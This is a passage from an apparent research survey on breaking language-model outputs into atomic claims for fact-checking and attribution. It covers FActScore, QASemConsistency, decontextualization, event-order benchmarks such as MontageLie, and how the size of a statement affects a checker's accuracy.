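Cattan and colleagues illustrate the method with a news article about a man with measles who died in Swansea. A post-mortem could not establish whether measles was the main cause of death, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. A machine-written summary wrongly stated that the man had died of measles, that the inquest had already opened and been adjourned, and that the post-mortem had failed to establish how he caught the disease.

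With FActScore's instructions, a language model split the summary into five claims. The article supports only the claim that a post-mortem took place, so the score is 1/5. An older method, Q², takes noun phrases from the summary, writes a question about each, and compares the summary's answer with the article's. It also scores the summary 1/5, partly because its questions repeat the summary's mistakes. For example, it asks "Who died of measles?" and rejects the answer "a man", although a man did die. The pairs from QASemConsistency give a score of 7/12.

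| Predicate | Question and answer | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|
| died/death | Who died? A man | Yes |
| died/death | How someone died? From measles | No |
| failed | What failed to do something? A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| failed | What did something fail to do? To establish how he got the illness | No |
| got | Who got something? A man | Yes |
| got | What did someone get? Measles | Yes |
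| opened | What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man | No |
| establish | What didn't establish something? A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| establish | What didn't something establish? How he got the illness | No |
| examination | Who was examined? A man who died of measles | Yes |
| examination | When was someone examined? Post-mortem | Yes |
| examination | Why was someone examined? To establish how he got the illness | No |

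The table separates the death, which the article reports, from its cause, which the article does not establish. FActScore's claim "The man died of measles" combines them, so a reader who sees it marked "no" cannot tell whether the man is alive or died of something else.

But 7/12 doesn't neutrally measure how much of the summary is right. Three of the five failures come from a single mistake about what the post-mortem was meant to establish. The answer "a man who died of measles" counts as supported because a man with measles was examined, even though the answer repeats the wrong cause of death. None of the twelve pairs mentions the inquest's adjournment, which FActScore's list counts as an error, though Cattan and colleagues left out a few pairs for brevity. The score rose from 20% to 58% although neither the text nor the source changed.

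Cases like this are common enough to matter. Cattan and colleagues collected human judgments on 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and AI search engine replies. For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others. Their method averaged 6.3 pairs per sentence, compared with 4.1 claims for FActScore.

To test whether the scores reflected how people see the errors, Cattan and colleagues asked people which of two texts was more faithful to its source. For 37 pairs of summaries, differences in the QASemConsistency score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these preferences, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.2 for Q² and 0.11 for a method in which people highlighted unsupported words. Some phrases are hard to highlight because they are only partly wrong. For example, "how he got the illness" misstates the aim of the post-mortem but correctly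 implies that the man was ill. For biographies, the correlations were 0.71 for QASemConsistency, 0.67 for FActScore and 0.81 for Q², but 16 pairs of texts are too few to rank the methods.

The question format also seems to help models judge support. When Cattan and colleagues had a small language model rewrite the pairs as statements, a larger model's accuracy on the summaries fell from 70.0% to 63.7%. They suggest that the question makes clear which detail is at issue. The small model may also have introduced errors while rewriting the pairs. Human raters, by contrast, were advised to turn each pair into a statement before judging it.

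Small units are much less suitable if a program has to answer the questions from scratch. Bouchard and colleagues turned claims into questions, asked a language model each question several times, and treated inconsistent answers as a sign of error. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" naturally becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give a different correct answer each time. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. A question based on the full sentence, which lists all five professions, works better because only the complete list is correct. In QASemConsistency, each question is already paired with its answer, so a question with several possible answers does no harm.

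### Grading a decomposition

A wrong split can make a text look better or worse than it is, so researchers also grade the splitting. Wanner and colleagues use the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A program that returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" has poor coverage. One that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" is unfaithful to the text, and one that keeps "philosopher and food critic" together has not split the sentence far enough.

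Statements that are faithful to the text keep its mistakes. Babbage was English, so if the text calls him French, a program that leaves out the word or corrects it would hide the mistake from the fact-checker. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns of a similar case in which the program replaces a false statement with one that gives a person's correct date of birth. The fact-checker then approves a claim that the language model never made.

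Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 long answers. They judged 409 to be faithful to the answer and 397 to be understandable on their own, and found that the model had missed only three claims. The other 13 extracted claims were accurate, but their meaning depended on the surrounding text. The sample of answers was small, and the researchers did not rate whether claims repeated one another.

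Coverage varies more between methods. Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify, SAFE, DnD, and VeriScore on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for all four. SAFE adds instructions to FActScore's prompt and then rewrites each claim to stand alone. DnD splits and rewrites in a single step, and VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. To measure coverage, they had a language model divide each sentence into small elements, such as the number of stars on the flag, and then look for each element in the claims.

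| System | Claims | Faithful to the text | Verifiable elements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore, but a higher count does not always mean better coverage. SAFE produced about 10,000 more claims than Claimify without covering more of the verifiable content. Some of the extra claims came from opinions and other material that Claimify had removed, and others may have repeated the same information.

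Faithful statements can leave out parts of other kinds of text too. *ReqGenX* (2026) used language models to split old software requirements documents into statements. The statements were generally faithful, but they covered only 75.6% to 87.2% of one document, depending on the model, and 88.8% to 93.5% of another.

Repetition is a weakness of DecompScore, which rises with every claim that the original sentence supports. Huang objects that a program could get a high score by paraphrasing the same claim again and again. Huang's remedy is to group claims if one entails the other, and to measure how evenly the claims are spread over the groups. If P(C) is the share of claims in group C, the measure, called semantic entropy, is

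−Σ P(C) log P(C).

Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39, while four versions of the same claim score 0. A program that returns the sentence unsplit also scores 0 but has perfect faithfulness and coverage, so Huang uses the three measures together.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of repetition in practice. The researchers trained a small language model to split sentences into claims and compared it with other methods, including FActScore and VeriScore. Three of them rated the claims without knowing which method had produced them, judging whether each claim was verifiable, faithful and clear, and whether the claims from a sentence were complete and free of duplicates. FActScore's claims were as complete as those of the new model and VeriScore, but they scored close to zero for uniqueness.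 Since a single duplicate was enough for a sentence to fail this test, the score means that almost every sentence produced at least one duplicate claim, not that most of the claims were duplicates.

Repetition matters for attribution because one mistake can count several times. Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's method often produces claims that each repeat the last and add one detail. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, it might produce the claims that he earned a degree, that he earned a degree in mathematics, and that he earned a degree in mathematics in 1948. All three would be false if Nash had no degree.

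The number of claims depends on the splitting model as well as the method. In the original FActScore study, PerplexityAI's biographies contained a little over four facts per sentence, after human correction. When Magomere and colleagues gave FActScore's prompt to a small Llama model, it produced nearly 11 claims per sentence for a set of PerplexityAI's sentences, while their own model produced 2.4. The wording of the prompt also makes a difference. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes another system for splitting sentences, gives all its models the same prompt because the separate prompts in earlier work had created gaps of up to 0.14 in Semantic-F1, a measure of quality.

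### Is there a smallest claim?

Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that any of these varying counts could be the right one. The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" obviously contains two claims, one for each state. But the claim about California also implies that California has implemented a ban of some kind, that at least one state has banned plastic bags, and that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson see no clear point at which to stop listing such claims, so they do not grade Claimify on how finely it splits text.

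The theories of Russell and Davidson rule out some of these steps. Wanner and colleagues do not treat existence as a property, so "California exists" is not one of their atomic claims. "California has implemented a ban" could still be one, since it relates a state to an event. They also don't require atomic claims to be independent. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein once proposed that the most elementary propositions were independent, but he abandoned the theory partly because of colours. If a spot is red all over, it can't also be blue, so the truth of one simple statement about its colour affects the truth of another. Dropping the independence requirement avoids this problem but allows overlapping claims, each of which FActScore counts separately.

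Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, call the definition of "atomic" contentious and also draw on Russell. They define an atomic claim as an indivisible fact about an individual or a relation between individuals. It must also be verifiable, make sense without its context, and keep enough information to match the original text. This last condition limits how finely a statement can be split. The rating guidelines of Magomere and colleagues use the example "James was born in 1998", which could be split into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both are true if the original is true, but together they don't give the year of his birth.

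Zhang and colleagues had people split 500 Chinese answers by hand, following their definition. This produced 4,956 claims from 2,484 factual sentences, or about two per sentence. FActScore's English biographies had about twice as many per sentence. The definition may not be the only reason, since the languages and subjects also differ, but appealing to Russell doesn't settle how many claims a sentence contains.

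QASemConsistency uses a firmer rule, based on grammar. It stops splitting when a unit contains one predicate and one argument, and people can largely agree on what those are. An argument can still be a long phrase that contains other predicates, such as "an inquest into the death of a man". Two principled rules can also split the same text differently. QASemConsistency treats "April 29, 1980" as a single argument, whereas Wanner and colleagues criticize methods that fail to separate the month, the day and the year.

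Another approach is to choose the size of a statement according to its purpose. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a method for answering questions from conflicting documents, has its evaluation model split a conjunction whenever the evidence might support one part and not the other. This rule separates California from New York, because a source could mention only one of them, but it gives no reason to split further into statements such as "California exists". The rule avoids the need to find indivisible facts, but it depends on a guess about what the sources might contain.

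Magomere and colleagues make the size of a claim depend partly on the checker. When they trained their model, part of the reward depended on whether the claims it wrote led a particular fact-checking model to the right verdict. They don't specify how small a claim should be, because they assume that each checker works best with claims of a certain size and that this size can't be observed directly. The same sentence might therefore need a different split for a different checker.

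## What meaning is lost when a statement leaves its passage?

A statement can lose meaning in two ways when a program extracts it from a passage. Some of its words may depend on the surrounding text, as "she" depends on an earlier name. Meaning can also lie in the connections between statements, such as the order of events or the reason for one of them. A program can rewrite the statement to replace "she" with the name, but no single statement contains the order of events.

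### Making a sentence stand alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without its passage. *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the term to Parikh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the result as a sentence that a reader can interpret on its own and that keeps the truth-conditional meaning the original had in its passage. This is almost the same as the definition of an explicature.

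One of their examples comes from a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the football World Cup, which contains the words "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewritten sentence replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". "Thus far" can stay because it depends on the article's date, not on its other sentences.

The definition excludes anything a speaker suggests but doesn't state. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that it lost the 2018 final, they will infer that the answer is no. Choi and colleagues treat that "no" as a suggestion, so the rewritten sentence need not convey it.

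People rewrote thousands of Wikipedia sentences for the study. In the larger of its two collections, 60% of the sentences needed edits to stand alone, 31% already could, and 9% were too hard to rewrite with small changes. One of the hard ones begins "The metals' ratios are even greater", which makes sense only to someone who has just read how much heat it takes to melt ice. Other kinds of text would probably have produced more failures, since a pilot study found news and literary writing much harder to rewrite than an encyclopedia. Choi and colleagues also excluded plot summaries.

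### How much context to add

Replacing a pronoun with a name is often not enough to show who a statement is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986," from a biography of a Swedish footballer called Ann Jansson. If a program replaces "She" with only her name, a page about a different Ann Jansson may seem to support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes clear which one is meant. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF would identify her more precisely, but a source would then have to confirm the birth date and the club as well as the medal.

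Gunjal and Durrett therefore require a rewritten statement, which they call a molecular fact, to have enough context to identify its subject, and no more. To make the second requirement exact, let ℰ(m) be the set of documents that fully support a version m of the statement. The best version is the one with the largest ℰ(m) among those that have enough context. By this rule, "rugby player" is a better description of a man called Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents would support it.

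Nobody can count those documents in practice. Their system instead prompts GPT-4 to say whether several people share the same name. If so, GPT-4 picks a type of detail, such as profession or birth year, and adds that detail to the statement. The method therefore depends on the other people having appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Adding too much context to a statement changes what it means. A program rewrote "The album was released in 2018" as "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". This adds the claim that the album is a compilation, so a source that confirms only the release date no longer supports the whole statement.

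To see how often this happens, Gunjal and Durrett looked for statements that had gained a second fact from the same answer when rewritten. They had a model write articles that supported everything in the answer except the added fact, and noted when an automatic checker changed its verdict to "not supported". After inspecting these cases by hand, they concluded that needless additions had caused the change in 1.7% of the statements rewritten with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% of those rewritten with a simpler prompt. At the higher rate, a biography with 35 statements would contain about three that a checker could reject because of a detail that wasn't in the original sentence.

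In these cases the extra detail came from elsewhere in the answer, but Choi and colleagues also let people add background knowledge if it made a sentence easier to read, such as "an English naturalist and biologist" after Charles Darwin's name. The description is correct, but the original writer never asserted it. Strictly, the addition breaks their definition, since the longer sentence could be false when the shorter one is true.

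Adding too little context to a statement is also risky. Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 statements from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human verdict and, for a supported statement, relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for plain atomic statements, 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting, 74.7% for molecular facts and 76.2% with the simpler prompt.

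The simpler prompt did best here partly because this test does not penalize excess detail. In a small check of 25 statements by hand, 13 of the molecular facts were both clear and free of needless detail, compared with six of SAFE's statements and four from the simpler prompt. More worryingly, no method caught most of the errors. Of the statements that people had marked as unsupported, the checker judged only 22.4% correctly in atomic form and 38.8% as molecular facts.

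### Conditions, hedges and qualifiers

Statements may lose conditions more often than names. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four people to examine 451 statements that SAFE had extracted from models' answers to 14 questions. About 13% were incomplete. Of these, half had lost a condition, 38% contained an unclear reference, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison.

One of the statements was "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". In the full answer, this prediction applied only if people stopped wanting gold for jewelry. A forecast that gold will fall for some other reason might appear to support the shortened statement, although it is irrelevant to the original claim.

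A program can avoid this by keeping every condition in the statement, but the statement then becomes large again, and one wrong detail makes all of it fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) looks for a compromise, using the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". VeriScore extracts this as one claim, so a wrong year would give a score of 0 out of 1. RefChecker, which splits text into triples, produces (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and puts the date and the exclusion in separate triples. The first triple then gives France's population without a date.

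TriQua keeps that triple as a core and attaches the date and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. A language model checks the core and its qualifiers together and marks the part that is wrong. The core and each qualifier count as one unit each, so the sentence would score 2/3 if only the date were wrong. Hedges and negations have to stay in the core, because moving "not" into a qualifier would make the core mean the opposite of the text.

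Partial credit makes sense only if the core of a statement can be right when a qualifier is wrong. Suppose a statement gives a population of 64.5 million excluding the overseas departments, but the source's 64.5 million includes them. A checker could mark only the exclusion as wrong and award 2/3, or it could just as reasonably decide that the number is wrong for the territory described.

The table compares the three systems when all of them use the same large Qwen model. The biographies are 157 that ChatGPT wrote, taken from the FActScore study, and the long answers are 200 that GPT-4 wrote on a wide range of subjects. The Qwen model also judged whether the extracted claims were faithful and could stand alone. A second judge, GLM-5, gave somewhat different percentages but ranked the systems in the same order on both measures. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims both lower the F1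 score in the last row.

| Measure | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores for biographies | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Average distance from those scores (0 to 1 scale) | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| Claims faithful to the long answer | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Claims from long answers that can stand alone | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| F1 score for checking short claims | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

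For biographies the differences are tiny. TriQua's scores were closest to the human scores with all five models that Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tried, but RefChecker's rankings of the biographies were closer to the human rankings with three of them. TriQua's clearest gain is in faithfulness to long answers, where bare triples represent abstract claims poorly. VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own more often than TriQua's, though sometimes because VeriScore had added context that the text did not contain. On short claims TriQua scored higher than both other methods, but the same model scored slightly higher still, at 86.2, when it checked each claim without splitting it.

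### Faithful copies, misleading summaries

Even if every statement is clear and has all its conditions, the connections between statements can be lost. Decontextualization sometimes removes them on purpose. Choi and colleagues had people delete linking words such as "therefore" so that a sentence could stand alone, but this also removed the link between the sentence and the reason given before it.

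With this problem in mind, Rashkin and colleagues asked people to rate whole summaries of news articles instead of separate sentences. An article may support each of two parts of a summary but not what they convey together, because the events are in a different order or a pronoun now seems to refer to the wrong person or thing. But rating whole summaries is slow. Experienced raters spent an average of 264 seconds on each one, compared with 73 on a reply in a conversation.

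Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often such faults occur in summaries made entirely of text copied from the source article. One article says that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top, but that they leave tons of trash behind. The next sentence begins "That's why" and reports that an Indian army team will climb the mountain to collect some of it. A summarizing program copied the sentence about failed climbers and the one about the army but left out the mention of trash between them, so the army seems to be going because climbers fail. Another program joined fragments of the same article in a way that suggests more than 200 climbers died cleaning up.

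The researchers had 16 programs summarize 100 articles and found at least one problem in 30.3% of the 1,600 summaries. Most of the problems were gaps rather than false connections. A reference was unclear in 15.4% of the summaries, and 10.7% contained an incomplete link, such as an opening "But" with nothing before it. A reference pointed to the wrong thing in 3.9%, and 1.1% falsely connected two pieces of text. The summary misled readers in some other way in 4.9%, such as through a biased selection.

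This breakdown may explain why Rashkin and colleagues reported far fewer problems with summaries of articles from the same news collection. Their raters first set aside a tenth of the summaries from a program that copies sentences as impossible to interpret, which would have removed many with gaps. They found that the article supported 99.4% of the rest. Automatic measures did not reliably detect the faults either. Four existing measures of faithfulness correlated at only 0.05 to 0.37 with the number of problem types people found in a summary.

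### One name, several people

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography in which a Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages about two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Every statement in the biography has support on some Wikipedia page, so its FActScore is 100%, but the man it describes never existed. Citation recall would not detect the error either, because a system could cite a supporting page after each sentence.

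To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave language models five passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography with citations. Three people then rated 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models.

The raters also applied a stricter score, D-FActScore. They grouped the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person, chose the Wikipedia page that best matched each group, and checked every statement in the group against that page alone. The rest of the calculation is the same as for FActScore.

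| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama (13 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu (13 billion parameters) | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. It was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at telling people apart. Each of its biographies appeared to describe one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. These models are long out of date, but the weakness of FActScore doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

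A program can repair some of this damage by rewriting each statement to identify the person. For example, no page supports the claim that Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970. Gunjal and Durrett's experiment with 726 statements used these same biographies, and its modest results show how hard the repair is. The program has to work out who a reader would think the biography is about, even though it describes no real person.

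### True events in the wrong order

When a statement leaves its passage, the order of events can be lost, and describing the people involved cannot restore it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A second version contains the same events but puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

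The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, with four false versions of each. To make a false version, a language model split the true summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. The researchers told it to avoid needless linking phrases, so the false order shows mainly in the sequence of the sentences.

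The difficulty of a false version depends on how many pairs of events it reverses. If there are n events and the new order π reverses Inv(π) pairs, the degree of shuffling is

Inv(π) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The share of event pairs whose order is reversed is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the easiest versions and between 0.05 and 0.15 for the hardest. A summary with six events has 15 pairs, so the hardest version reverses only one or two of them. Two people checked 200 of the false texts and found that nearly all left the events themselves unchanged.

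An evaluator's score on MontageLie is roughly the chance that it rates a true summary above a false one, so guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.45%, and methods that check one sentence at a time reached 56.63% at best. The best existing evaluator was GPT-4o mini, which read the source and the whole summary together and scored 64.23%. It is a small model from 2024, so current models may do much better at reading the whole text. A better model would not improve FActScore's result much, because FActScore never compares one event with another.

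### Adding the connections to the list

One could reply that a connection is also a statement, so a program can add it to the list and check it like the others. The source contradicts the false statement "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John." Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but no source would support a third statement that one causes the other.

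VeriFact finds words in the answer that none of SAFE's statements cover, and has three language models check whether those words express a relation of time, cause or condition. If any of the three detects such a relation, a model writes it as an extra statement. In the answer about gold, SAFE's statements had lost the link between cause and effect that the word "making" expressed. Human annotators found an average of 1.24 missing relations per answer, compared with 24.5 extracted statements. VeriFact reduced the number of missing relations by 37%.

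The models are not very good at recognizing a missing relation or an incomplete statement. Agreement between a single model and people averaged 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accepting a relation whenever any of the three models flags it finds 85% of those that people found, but also produces false alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider these mostly harmless because the extra statements can still be correct, but each extra statement changes the denominator of a score.

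The search also starts from words, so it can find "making" or "because" but not an order that only the sequence of sentences conveys, as in MontageLie. VeriFact doesn't look for contrasts either. It is hard to see what in a source could support a "but", since most linguists hold that replacing "and" with "but" doesn't change whether a sentence is true.

A statement that connects two others also repeats them. "Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain" contains both facts, so if either were wrong, the mistake would count twice. Since both facts are true and only the connection is false, this absurd sentence would score 2/3. TriQua can attach a cause to a core triple as a qualifier, which avoids repeating the core but still gives partial credit.

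The number of possible connections also grows quickly with the number of statements. A biography with 35 statements has 595 pairs. A reader would infer a connection in only some of them, and someone has to decide which.

For the order of events, Zheng and colleagues avoid listing the pairs. Their method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks each one against the source. It then has a language model sort the supported events twice, once as they happen in the source and once as they happen in the summary. Let S_E and S_D be the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, S_O the share of event pairs that are in the same order in both lists, and α the share of all statements that are events. The score is

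α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D.

DoveScore, which splits the text and then restores the order, got 65.25% on MontageLie using GPT-4o mini at every step, about 15 points more than FActScore with the same model. But it was only one point ahead of GPT-4o mini given the whole summary at once, and on the hardest versions it was slightly behind, at 57.87% against 58.57%.

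## How small should the statement and the cited passage be?

A citation links a piece of generated text to a piece of a source, and both pieces can vary in size. Small statements let the reader see exactly which detail lacks support, and small passages are quick to read. But a small statement may leave out a condition that was in the original text, and a sentence taken from a source, like a generated one, can depend on the sentences around it. Researchers have mostly tested the two sizes in separate experiments.

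### Does splitting make the verdict more accurate?

*CREDENCE* gives the usual argument for checking small statements. Suppose a claim has three parts, and the evidence strongly supports two but contradicts the third. A checker that evaluates the whole claim at once may accept it because the support outweighs the contradiction. In one such claim, the wrong part concerned how a type of neuron degenerates, and the checker detected the error only when it was given that part alone. Magomere and colleagues found a similar fault in their own system, where the checker sometimes accepted a complex statement on partial evidence if the statement had not been split.

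Splitting claims into smaller statements doesn't reliably help with checking them. *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a model for checking claims against documents, reports that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's verdicts and had mixed effects on specialized checkers. Each claim typically produced two to four statements, which multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four.

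Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why studies of splitting disagree. They used three prompts to split texts that included claims from Wikipedia and longer replies from ChatGPT. A program searched for evidence on each statement, and a checker scored the statement from 0 to 1. They then took the harmonic mean of each text's scores and counted the text as supported if the mean was above 0.5. A harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest score, so a text with three statements at 0.9 and one at 0.2 gets 0.48 and does not count as supported.

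The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Text and checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT replies, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
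| ChatGPT replies, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to harm strong checkers. But the gains in this table never exceed about two points and went mostly to checkers that were little better than guessing, while the losses reach nine points.

### How the errors accumulate

To find the cause, Hu and colleagues examined texts that the checker had judged correctly until a program split them. Some splits left out a detail or a logical connection, and others were vague, repetitive or unfaithful to the text. According to one reply, the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's prompt produced the statement "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves unclear what the factor affects and what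 "its" refers to. VeriScore's prompt dropped the sentence about success.

Better splitting can repair some of this damage. After a model checked FActScore's statements for such errors and revised them, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT replies rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score for unsplit text.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where the original text has complexity k₀ and the statements have a lower average complexity k₁. Let e be the chance that a search for evidence misleads the checker, and E the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and making several searches. The gain from splitting is

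A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e).

They did not measure e or E, but a calculation with invented figures shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose the program leaves each statement intact 98% of the time, the checker accepts an intact, supported statement 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. Suppose also that the checker rejects damaged statements, and that a claim passes only if all its statements do. A fully supported claim with n statements then passes with probability

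(0.98 × 0.95)ⁿ = 0.931ⁿ.

This is 87% for two statements, 75% for four and 56% for eight. A checker that accepts 80% of such claims when it reads them whole would do better if they were split into two statements, but worse if they were split into four. One that accepts 60% would still do better with four statements, but not with eight.

Wrong acceptances do not build up like this. For a claim with one false part to pass, the checker must miss that part or the program must drop or correct it, and every other statement must pass too. When every statement must pass, splitting claims further tends to catch more false claims but also reject more sound ones.

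To test the trade-off directly, Hu and colleagues assembled 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's replies. They had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of statements and then measured the F1 score of the final verdicts.

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | 3 statements | 6 statements | 9 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
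| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made the verdict worse. Longer texts gained from some splitting, but scores were best when there were no more statements than sentences. FActScore usually produces far more, about four facts per sentence.

Each statement can keep its own verdict and citation, so attribution doesn't need a single verdict on the whole text. An error then affects only one statement, but having more statements creates more chances for error. At the rates assumed above, the checker would still wrongly reject two or three statements in a biography with 35 supported ones. A reader may accept that in return for seeing which details have support, so these experiments don't rule out small statements, though they do show that a smaller unit isn't automatically easier to judge.

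### Fitting the statement to the checker

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, asked whether each checker has its own best size of statement. They defined a statement's atomicity as log₂ of the number of pieces of information it contains, so one piece gives 0 and four pieces give 2. They made larger claims, of up to 16 pieces, by repeatedly joining pairs of the atomic facts that people had corrected for the FActScore study. They also split the facts into smaller statements, some of them trivial, such as "String exists", which came from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*.

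One study measured a checker's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Across the study's tests, confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest at a different statement size for each of three checkers: one piece of information for a Llama 3 model, two for an older Llama model, and four for a T5 model trained for this kind of checking.

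Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether to split each statement in two. They rewarded the network when splitting made the checker more confident. For claims with two or four pieces, it raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with four fixed prompts.

Accuracy improved only for claims from PerplexityAI, by 0.12 on average. With retrieved evidence and four pieces per claim, the checker reached the right verdict on 66% of PerplexityAI's claims when the network split them, compared with 41% to 60% when the fixed prompts did. For ChatGPT's claims, the figures were 65% with the network and 81% to 89% with the fixed prompts. Lu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's claims were too hard for the checker, so it became more confident without becoming more accurate.

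Their use of the strict rule may be another reason. In the tests without retrieved evidence, several fixed prompts scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-piece claims and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's. A checker that rejected every claim would be expected to get these scores if most of ChatGPT's claims contained an error. A method that accepts more claims would then look better on PerplexityAI's text and worse on ChatGPT's, whether or not it had found the right size.

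The best size can also change as models improve. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims that contain numbers, reports that splitting the claims improved the F1 score by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports the opposite, also for numerical claims. Some of the smaller questions were about side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the main point. The model also made several attempts at each claim, which already covered its different aspects, so splitting added little.

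The form of the unit matters as well as its size. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that accuracy fell when a program sorted each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. Using ordinary atomic claims instead recovered most of the lost accuracy on short claims.

### Small statements need matching evidence

If a program splits a claim but leaves the evidence in one block, the checker still has to find the relevant part for each statement. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 statements, and people marked the sentences in news articles that showed whether each statement was true. A Qwen model then judged the rumours.

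| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Statements with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Statements with correct verdicts, only the matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Statements without verdicts, only the matching evidence for each | 0.549 |

The best result depended on telling the model which statements were true, which a real system would not know. When the model used its own verdicts on the statements, it scored 0.596 with matching evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence. On another collection, where nobody had marked the matching evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. A designer who makes statements smaller therefore has to narrow the evidence to match each one, and even then the checker may struggle to combine the separate verdicts.

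Splitting also affects the search for evidence. An earlier study, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024), compared three kinds of statement for finding sentences that support an existing answer: whole sentences, FActScore's atomic facts, and larger units that a model produced given the user's question. The larger units mostly break at conjunctions and leave out remarks that do not answer the question.

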